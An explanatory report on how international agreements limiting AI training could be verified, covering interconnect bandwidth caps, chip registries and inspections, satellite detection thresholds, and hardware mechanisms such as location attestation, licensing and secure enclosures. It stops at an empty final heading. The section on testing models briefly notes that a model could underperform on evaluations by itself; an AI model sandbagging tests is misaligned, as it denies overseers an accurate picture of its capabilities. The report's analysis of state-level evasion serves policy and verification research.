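# Verifying International Agreements on AI Development: The Proposed Mechanisms and the Limits on Interconnect Bandwidth

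## What an agreement would have to check, and how AI chips exchange data

In arms control, and now in AI policy, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. For AI, researchers mostly have in mind agreements that would restrict the *training* of very capable models. Training is the computation that turns a large body of data into a working system, and for the most advanced models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Unlike algorithms or data, chips are bulky physical objects that inspectors can count and monitor by camera, so most proposed verification mechanisms (processes or tools that give one party evidence that another is keeping to agreed rules) start with them.

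No agreement of this kind exists. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover incident notification rather than comprehensive rules. President Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

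The United States and China distrust each other. Jake Sullivan, national security advisor under President Biden, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes that answer to show how contested one-sided restraint is. Verification would address Vance's worry better than the Chinese one, because an inspection may show whether Chinese chips are training a model but not why Washington proposed the limit.

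### Prover, verifier and the cheating to expect

If the two governments nevertheless banned training runs above a certain size, each would need a way to confirm that the other was complying. Satellites would show each government the other's largest data centres without needing permission, but not what the chips inside compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls such methods unilateral and argues that this gap limits their use here. It describes cooperative verification, in which the monitored state takes part, as more promising.

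In the literature, the party that must show its compliance is called the *prover* and the party that checks it is the *verifier*, terms taken from computer security. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government that constrains the companies on its territory. The verifier may be another government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons, or a third party like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a US–China agreement, each state would be both prover and verifier.

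Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the prover is a state with the best technical skills in the world and physical access to its own chips, willing to spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and possibly billions more on evading the monitoring. It signs the agreement, admits inspectors and files declarations, but may lie in those declarations. Such a state could pay to train models in inefficient ways, so the fact that no company currently does so is little reassurance. Scher and Thiergart want mechanisms that raise the cost of a violation by orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, though they would accept a combination of weaker ones.

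A cheater's need for secrecy helps the verifier. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses the idea of a *covert adversary* from cryptography, one that cheats only when it expects to escape detection. If it gains G by cheating, loses C if exposed and has a probability p of being detected, it complies as long as p × C is greater than G. Unlike an open attacker, which can try as often as it likes, a covert adversary loses the first time the verifier catches it, so much of the verification can rely on random checks.

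This reasoning has limits. p should be the chance of a finding that the prover cannot explain away, and Cankaya concedes that a mismatch in the records might come from a software bug or a faulty chip as easily as from fraud. A verifier that treats every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Even certain detection will not deter a state that values the forbidden model more than everything it would lose by exposure.

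Cankaya also assumes that the verifier may try to use the monitoring to steal the prover's models, code and data. An *interconnect limit* caps the data that may pass into or out of a group of chips per second. It is appealing largely because inspectors can check the cables and switches without seeing anything the chips are working on.

### Three goals and three sub-problems

Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024 and reissued the paper as a preprint in June 2025, organise the field around three goals. They picked them as illustrations, not as the best content for a treaty:

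- locating AI chips;
- showing that chips in known places are not doing a large training run;
- showing that an evaluation is authentic, which includes showing that the model a state submits for testing is the one it really trained or uses.

For the training goal, their plan is to find the chips, set aside facilities too small to matter, and check the rest. The weakest step is setting facilities aside, because if a developer can spread one training run over many sites, several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do what the agreement forbids. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that this will work with little loss of efficiency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the paper, also points out in its *Summary* that most chips that can run a model can also train one, so a state that says it only runs models needs some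 way to prove it beyond showing its chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cut the problem up differently. Their principle is that wherever enough computing capacity exists to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control. Control can fail in three ways:

| Sub-problem | What success would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Escape from control | No monitored facility breaks the agreement |
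| Uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips that could contribute to a violation go to monitored facilities |
| Hidden capacity | The verifier finds all existing chips that could do so, and brings them under monitoring |

Showing that known chips are not used for large training runs addresses the problem of escape. Locating chips covers two problems, acquisition and hidden capacity, which are worth separating because new chips come from a handful of factories while old ones could be anywhere. Testing the right model falls outside this scheme, which deals with control of hardware. An interconnect limit helps only with escape, because it constrains chips the verifier already knows about and not those in an undeclared warehouse. Baker and colleagues observe that a rational prover will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

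### Weights, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model in Scher and Thiergart's worked examples, has 405 billion of them. Text enters and leaves the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token (2^17 is 131,072). Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. *Inference* means running the trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs.

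A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. The usual estimate is six FLOP per weight per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An agreement can set its threshold as a total number of FLOP (proposed ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27) or cap a facility's computing power in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, authors often express that power in *H100-equivalents*, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A FLOP total is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a threshold based on it soon becomes outdated because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

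These sizes explain why training depends on networks. Scher and Thiergart assume that an H100 achieves 400 trillion FLOP per second in practice. At that rate, a group of 128 chips would need more than 23 years for the Llama run. With 128 such groups (about 16,000 chips), the run would take roughly ten weeks if the groups could work on one model together.

### What crosses the network in a training step

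The simplest way to combine the groups is *data parallelism*, in which every group holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. A group with fast links among its own chips is a *pod*, and the cables and switches that join chips and pods are the *interconnect*. With Llama's figures, one step goes like this:

1. Each pod receives its share of the text, 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens. At 17 bits per token that is 278 kilobytes (KB), the size of a small photograph.
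2. The pod runs the text through its copy of the model and compares the predicted tokens with the real ones.
3. Working backwards from the errors, it computes the *gradient*, a list with one correction for every weight. Steps 2 and 3 take about six seconds on 128 H100s, and during them nothing needs to leave the pod.
4. The pod sends its gradient out. At 16 bits for each of 405 billion weights, this comes to about 810 gigabytes (GB).
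5. A central server averages the gradients from all the pods and returns the average, so another 810 GB enters each pod.
6. Every pod applies the same correction, which keeps the copies identical, and the next step begins.

The central server is a simplification. Real clusters more often pass partial results from pod to pod in a ring, and they may start sending the gradient while the chips are still computing. In the standard method, each pod still has to send data the size of the model and receive the same amount back, nearly a million times over the whole Llama run. Low-communication training compresses what the pods send or has them send it less often.

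### What crosses the network in an inference request

1. The user's prompt arrives as tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes up about 2 KB.
2. The chips process the whole prompt at once, a phase engineers call *prefill*.
3. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, the *decode* phase. Each token depends on the ones before it, so decode typically runs much more slowly than prefill.
4. The new tokens leave the pod, again at about 2 KB per thousand.

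The operator moves those 810 GB of weights into the chips' memory once, when loading the model, and they stay there for any number of requests. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pod training Llama by data parallelism needs about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of a pod serving it, before any attempt to reduce the traffic in either case. An interconnect limit would fall between those two bandwidths.

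Real services send more than 17 bits per token. Chat services commonly send each token as soon as it is generated, and Cankaya and colleagues put the formatting around it at about 200 bytes, roughly a hundred times the size of the token. Whoever sets a bandwidth limit therefore has to decide whether the pod may send this formatting or whether a server outside the pod should add it.

### Splitting the model itself

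Data parallelism requires a pod to hold the whole model, but a single server often can't. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, less than Llama's weights take up at 16 bits each. Developers therefore split the model as well as the data, in both training and inference.

*Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic within each layer across several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results at every layer, so they need the fastest links available. *Pipeline parallelism* places successive layers on different groups of chips, and each group passes its intermediate results, called *activations*, to the next. In training, gradients for those activations also travel back. In Llama, the activations for one token are 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 33 KB, compared with about 2 bytes for the token itself.

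Pipeline parallelism produces heavy traffic compared with inference, but the amount depends on the number of tokens processed and the width of the model's layers, not on the total number of weights. A developer trying to train under a bandwidth cap could therefore choose a model with many narrow layers. A cap based only on data parallelism would not account for this option.

### Network layers, bits and bytes

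Network speeds are usually measured in bits per second, and memory and file sizes in bytes, which are eight bits each. A small b stands for bits and a capital B for bytes, so 1 Mb/s (megabit per second) is 125 KB/s. The sources use both units, sometimes in adjacent columns. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's speed as 450 GB/s inside its server and 400 Gbit/s beyond it. The second figure equals 50 GB/s, one ninth of the first.

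A data centre's network has roughly three layers. The speeds for the inner two are per chip and come from SemiAnalysis. The speed for the outer layer comes from Cankaya and colleagues and is per link, and a site may have many links.

| Layer | What it joins | Speed in bits | Speed in bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within a server or rack | 8 chips in most systems, 72 in Nvidia's rack-sized ones | about 3,600–7,200 Gb/s | about 450–900 GB/s |
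| Between servers and racks | The chips of a whole cluster | 400–800 Gb/s | 50–100 GB/s |
| To the outside | The data centre, the internet and other sites | 100 Gb/s | 12.5 GB/s |

Engineers call traffic among the machines inside a data centre *east-west* and traffic with the outside world *north-south*. A training run in one building produces almost entirely east-west traffic, because the machines exchange gradients with each other and little has to enter or leave the building until someone removes the finished weights. Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the north-south links, and they acknowledge that this guards against the removal of results but does not directly prevent the hidden work that produced them.

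The example pod of 128 H100s fills 16 ordinary eight-chip servers, so an interconnect limit at the pod's boundary would apply at the middle layer of the network. Chips inside the pod would communicate at full speed, but Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the pod's connection to everything else to about 1 Mb/s in each direction.

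## Finding and counting the chips

An interconnect limit, like every other check on what chips are doing, covers only the chips the verifier knows about. A state could show that its 100,000 declared chips spent the year serving chatbots while another 20,000 ran in a building no inspector had visited. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier can rule out a secret project once it has accounted for nearly all AI chips and knows that they are being used for something else.

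A verifier could look for the data centres or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart would do both but rely mainly on tracking the chips, because the data centres may be too small to find. If a developer split a forbidden run among sites of 5,000 H100s, each site would draw only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. States have many places to put a load of that size. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same run keeps needing less power.

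A search for data centres would also cover a lot of computing unrelated to AI. More than 80% of data-centre power went to other work when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and some data centres run classified government networks. But AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might be enough if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips.

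### Declaration, count and cameras

The low-technology way of tracking chips needs political consent but no new inventions:

1. Each state declares the data centres that hold AI chips and lists the chips in a registry, with their owners and locations. Anyone who sells a chip has to update the entry.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there.
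3. If chips could leave and return between visits, inspectors add tamper-evident seals, cameras and perimeter controls.
4. Inspectors come back at times the operator can't predict and draw a new sample.
5. New chips enter the registry at the factory, and inspectors follow them to a declared site.

Chips that report their own location could replace some of the visits, but only if a state with physical possession of the chips could not break their security.

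An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random will find at least one gap with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, however large the site is. But 1% of a 300,000-chip site is 3,000 chips. To have the same chance of detecting that 1,000 are missing there, the inspector would have to check about 900.

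This arithmetic holds only if inspectors can tell a working chip from a fake. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits. Treaty inspectors would probably have to turn on the sampled chips and time a known computation, not just read serial numbers.

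A count of chips also needs to be checked against an independent figure, such as import records, to show whether any are missing. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at the company's sites. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware from public sources, includes the missing GPUs, roughly 50,000, among alleged diversions but does not treat them as proven smuggling.

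Declaring most of the world's chips would involve few parties. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Scher and Thiergart also propose moving chips into a small number of monitored buildings, without changing who owns them, so that inspectors have fewer places to watch.

### Following new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is technically feasible today, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins these chips to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Under the proposed regime, inspectors would follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation, and any plant they could not track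 would have to stop production. As a last resort, the parties could halt all chip production.

Their analysis does not cover commercial or sovereignty objections, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These are large omissions. China makes its own AI chips, so American officials would need access to Chinese factories or would have to trust someone who had it.

Export controls provide some evidence of how shipment tracking works in practice. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). Trade records suggest that smuggling was the reason. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled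 chips. C4ADS (2026) also traced diverted chips through government records and trade data, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

Reselling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so nobody at the receiving end has to report them. A treaty would make the chips easier to track by obliging the Chinese government to declare them. But the known smugglers are mostly companies and brokers, whereas a state that decided to cheat on a treaty could forge its own customs records.

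### Ten methods in three groups

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, including checking customs records. It groups the methods by what the suspected state has to agree to.

| Group | Method | What it looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National technical means: little or no access needed | Remote sensing | The appearance and heat of data centres and chip factories |
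| | Whistleblowers | Violations known to insiders |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster |
| | Customs data analysis | Movements of AI hardware and raw materials |
| | Financial intelligence | Large payments related to AI |
| Access-dependent: the state admits inspectors | Data centre inspections | The size of a site and whether its hardware follows the rules |
| | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a plant makes, and of what design |
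| | AI developer inspections | Evidence from interviews, documents, training records and perhaps code |
| Hardware-dependent: the parties agree on rules for the chips | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is, reported automatically |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, reported automatically |

Wasil and colleagues regard the national means as a good starting point, but weak against software violations or determined concealment. Inspections give firmer assurance if states will accept them. Rules for hardware could add further assurance, though they don't solve the problem of chips already in use. No single method is reliable, so Wasil and colleagues hope that each will cover the gaps in the others.

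For undeclared chips that already exist, the methods overlap less than the table suggests. Inspectors can only visit a building that someone has pointed them to, and an older chip without a tracking function won't report its location, so only the national means remain. Energy monitoring may not belong among them, since Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it depends on records from electricity companies, which a hostile government can withhold.

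### How small a site has to be to disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten try to find each detection method's "breaking point", the size below which a facility is too small for the method to detect. Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so their cooling equipment is the most useful sign visible from above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Where similar equipment or loads are common |
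| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings and heavy industry |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1,000 H100-equivalents don't include cooling towers, and at 100 H100-equivalents the condensers look like a shop's air conditioning.

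Smaller data centres are also harder to identify from their electricity use. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. An electricity company can see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have steady loads too. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At 100 kW, there are millions of comparable customers. Power data is still useful alongside images, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual electricity bill, unless its owner generates the power on site.

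Lowering the size threshold also increases the number of candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could work through a list of sites above 10 MW, but covering everything above 0.1 MW would be a much larger task, and the list would still omit any site disguised as something else.

Other sensors don't help much more. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but they still show only the outside of buildings, and they need access to the airspace. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors might pick up fans and compressors, even underground, but someone has to place them near the suspected site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

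The 10 MW line is based on a small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier for spotting data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection threshold could be anywhere in that range, which includes Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip site at 6 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure comes from this single analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't show that smaller ones could escape detection by an intelligence agency.

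The figure may also be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers recognise AI data centres by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They usually start from a news report, permit or company announcement, which a secret project would not provide. They acknowledge that they may miss many sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips pack more power into the same space.

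Satellites can find facilities of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that actively concealed facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 would go undetected, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

Whether a site of a given size matters depends on the agreement's ceiling for a training run. At 400 trillion FLOP per second for each H100, a hidden cluster would reach the proposed ceilings in these times:

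| H100-equivalents working together | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, satellites have a fair chance of finding any site that could break the agreement on its own. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the chips in a single shipping container could break it in under ten months. One draft agreement would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, partly because of distributed training, but none of these detection methods is much use for clusters that small.

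### A missing million

To gauge how much capacity might already be hidden, Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of these chips could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

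That million is a rough judgement based on numbers that are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents rather than counting chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips appear as 2.3 million. The totals are estimated from company revenues, prices and analysts' reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% ranges mostly span a factor of about two, whereas a million is only 5% of the total, so the gap could be an estimation error rather than real chips. The smaller owners are not especially secretive either. For example, Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the cloud company CoreWeave in this group, with 850 MW of active data centres.

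Koopmanschap and Barten also say that Epoch AI had located about 15% of the chips. That figure is from November 2025, when Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By 3 December 2026 its coverage had reached 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the increase comes from tracking more sites. Epoch AI now covers 99, most of them in the United States. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of a Chinese site once they know where it is. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Huawei's facility at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which works out at about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

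The stock has also grown. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of 20.2 million at the end of 2025 would now be about 50 million, and if 5% were still unaccounted for, the number missing would have risen from about 1 million to about 2.5 million.

Nobody could hide a million H100-equivalents in one place. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis that is currently the largest in the world, has about 1.5 million and draws more than 1,200 MW. Anyone hiding a million would have to scatter them, perhaps over 100 sites of 10,000. If those sites could train one model together, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in a month. A site working alone would need at least eight years to reach that total, but it could still pass 10^25 FLOP in a month. A low ceiling on training compute therefore fails if even 1% of the missing chips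 are in one secret building. With a high ceiling, the danger depends mostly on how well separate sites can work together.

It also matters who has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figure of 1.12 million for China excludes these chips, so a Chinese declaration of 1.1 million would match the public estimate but could omit more than a third of what the country has. China would have a similar problem checking American declarations. A 5% error in the estimated holdings of the five big American companies would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Epoch AI's figure for China.

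A good registry would shrink these numbers, because governments can demand records of sales that Epoch AI has to estimate. If inspectors track all new chips, the hidden stock can't grow after the agreement starts, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be needed only at the beginning. But the hidden chips could become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start. The parties could lower the ceiling to compensate, but then even smaller sites could break the agreement, and satellites and power records miss those sites.

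## Security hardware in or beside the chip

Seals and cameras can show that a chip has stayed in its declared building, but they don't show what the chip is computing, and inspectors need access to install them. Several groups have therefore proposed moving some of the checking into the hardware. A chip could prove roughly where it is, shut down if it lacks permission to run, or sign statements about its own work.

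These designs rely on a cryptographic *private key*, a secret number that a chip holds and uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip. If someone extracts the private key, they can use another computer to sign messages that appear to come from the chip.

### Location attestation

To locate a chip, a verifier times its replies:

1. The maker gives each chip its own private key and enters the public key in a registry.
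2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance.
5. Other servers repeat the test to narrow down the area.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so at 5 milliseconds each way, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 km. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, or in Singapore on a slow connection.

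A cheater can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip can appear further away than it is but not closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore describes the method as harder to fake than GPS. The verifier still has to trust the private key and the servers. With a stolen key, a cheater could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has a private key, but they don't know how well Nvidia has protected it.

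*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses the method as a way to enforce export controls. It rates timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most feasible approach, but warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. One is its precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. But under a US–China agreement, the worry would be Chinese chips moving from a declared site to a secret one in the same city, and a 20-mile margin would be too wide to detect the move.

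### Offline licensing

An offline licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before its owner has to ask for more. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlines the idea:

1. A regulator signs a licence for one chip and a set amount of computation.
2. The chip checks the signature.
3. A meter on the chip uses up the licence as the chip works.
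4. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new one.

The regulator can attach conditions to renewal. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest renewing a licence only if snapshots of the chip's memory match the work its operator declared. Without a condition like this, licensing limits how much each chip can compute but doesn't stop an owner from pooling many small licences for one large training run.

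Everyone has to trust the meter, the chip's record of spent licences and whoever holds the regulator's signing key. Makers could add a basic version of this system to existing chips by changing the *firmware*, the built-in code that controls the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on firmware, in which the attacker installs altered code and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the maker's signature. An unprotected chip may then accept the code.

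New chips could have stronger protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks licences and can switch off the circuits around it. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure would protect them all.

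### A second processor that watches the first

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG) combines a small, secure "guarantee processor" with an enclosure that protects it and the AI chip from tampering. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how it could check a limit on training:

1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors the data and instructions that pass through.
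2. It exchanges authenticated messages with the guarantee processors on other chips, so that together they can measure a training run spread over all of them.
3. It signs a statement that the run used less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or the developer's code.
4. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the private key. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

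The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a run that exceeds the limit or by encrypting the chip's traffic so that only a fixed group of chips can read it. The parties could change the rules through firmware updates that several states must sign.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between two kinds of enclosure. One that only shows signs of tampering is enough to verify past work, if inspectors can examine it. A promise about future work requires an enclosure that disables the chip if it is tampered with, because visible evidence of tampering won't deter a state that has decided to leave the agreement openly.

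A FlexHEG can be retrofitted to existing AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne's preferred retrofit would replace the network interface controller, which connects a chip to other servers. The controller already handles all traffic between them, and operators can buy it from a different manufacturer than the chip. The verifier would still have to trust the enclosure, the guarantee processor's maker and the measurements the processor receives. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance would be lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor.

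Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use from outside the chip, but it is far from a working FlexHEG. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes. The best existing enclosures protect cryptographic processors. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though someone broke an older IBM model. AI chips give off much more heat than cryptographic processors, which makes them harder to enclose.

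### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it is running and hide the data from the machine's owner. Two governments could use one to test a model without showing the evaluator its weights or the developer the test questions:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the test program.
2. The TEE loads the program and signs a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes.
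3. If the hash matches the approved program, the developer supplies the encrypted weights and the evaluator supplies the encrypted questions.
4. The TEE runs the test and releases only the score and a signed hash of the weights and of the code that runs the model.
5. TEEs in the data centres where the developer deploys the model sign hashes of what they are running, and the verifier compares them with the hash from the test.

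If the keys are secure, matching hashes show that these machines are running the tested model. They do not cover machines outside the scheme, where the developer could run a more capable model. To connect the tested model to a declared training run, the verifier would also have to repeat parts of that run.

Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a tiny change produces a different hash, so the released model's hash often won't match the tested model's. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of changes, which could show that the two models differ only slightly.

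None of this shows that the test was adequate. The evaluator may have asked about the wrong dangers or lacked the time and skill to find everything the model can do. A developer could train the model to underperform, or the model could do so by itself. Good evaluations may also require retraining the model or studying its internal workings, which is hard to specify in a program that both sides approve in advance. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to five years to develop a way to prove that a test has revealed a model's full capabilities, but add that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

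Nvidia already sells the basic technology, TEEs, under the name Confidential Computing. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, however, the feature worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### Lead times

The estimates depend on whether the parties can adapt existing chips or have to wait for new ones.

| Design | Existing chips | New chips |
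| --- | --- | --- |
| Location attestation | 2–4 years for timed replies; 2–3 years with a secure processor added beside the chip (Scher and Thiergart) | At least 2 years, if chips need better security (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Offline licensing | Early versions by firmware update "in the short term" (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years of development (CNAS), then about 4 years to spread widely (Ansari) |
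| FlexHEG | 1–2 years of development, then a year of production and fitting (Scher and Thiergart) | 3–5 years (Scher and Thiergart); 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips (Petrie and Aarne) |
| TEE for checking a model's identity | 1–4 years, if existing chips prove secure enough (Scher and Thiergart) | Multiple years, if they don't (Scher and Thiergart) |

The CNAS figures come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) and assume a serious effort by the leading chip firms. Scher and Thiergart's times for licensing and FlexHEGs likewise depend on someone starting the work, so any delay in starting pushes the dates back. IAPS is more optimistic about location, and thinks a software-only version is feasible and fairly cheap in the near future. Much of the difference arises because IAPS wants to catch smugglers, whereas Scher and Thiergart want to withstand the most capable states.

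Petrie and Aarne's range for new chips is the sum of two periods: one to four years to change the leading designs, and 2.7–3.9 years for newer chips to make the old ones uncompetitive. At the recent rate of growth, today's chips will make up only about 6% of the world's computing capacity in three years, but they will still exist and could be used to break an agreement with a fixed ceiling. Retrofits could cover only the old chips that inspectors can find.

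### What had shipped by late 2026

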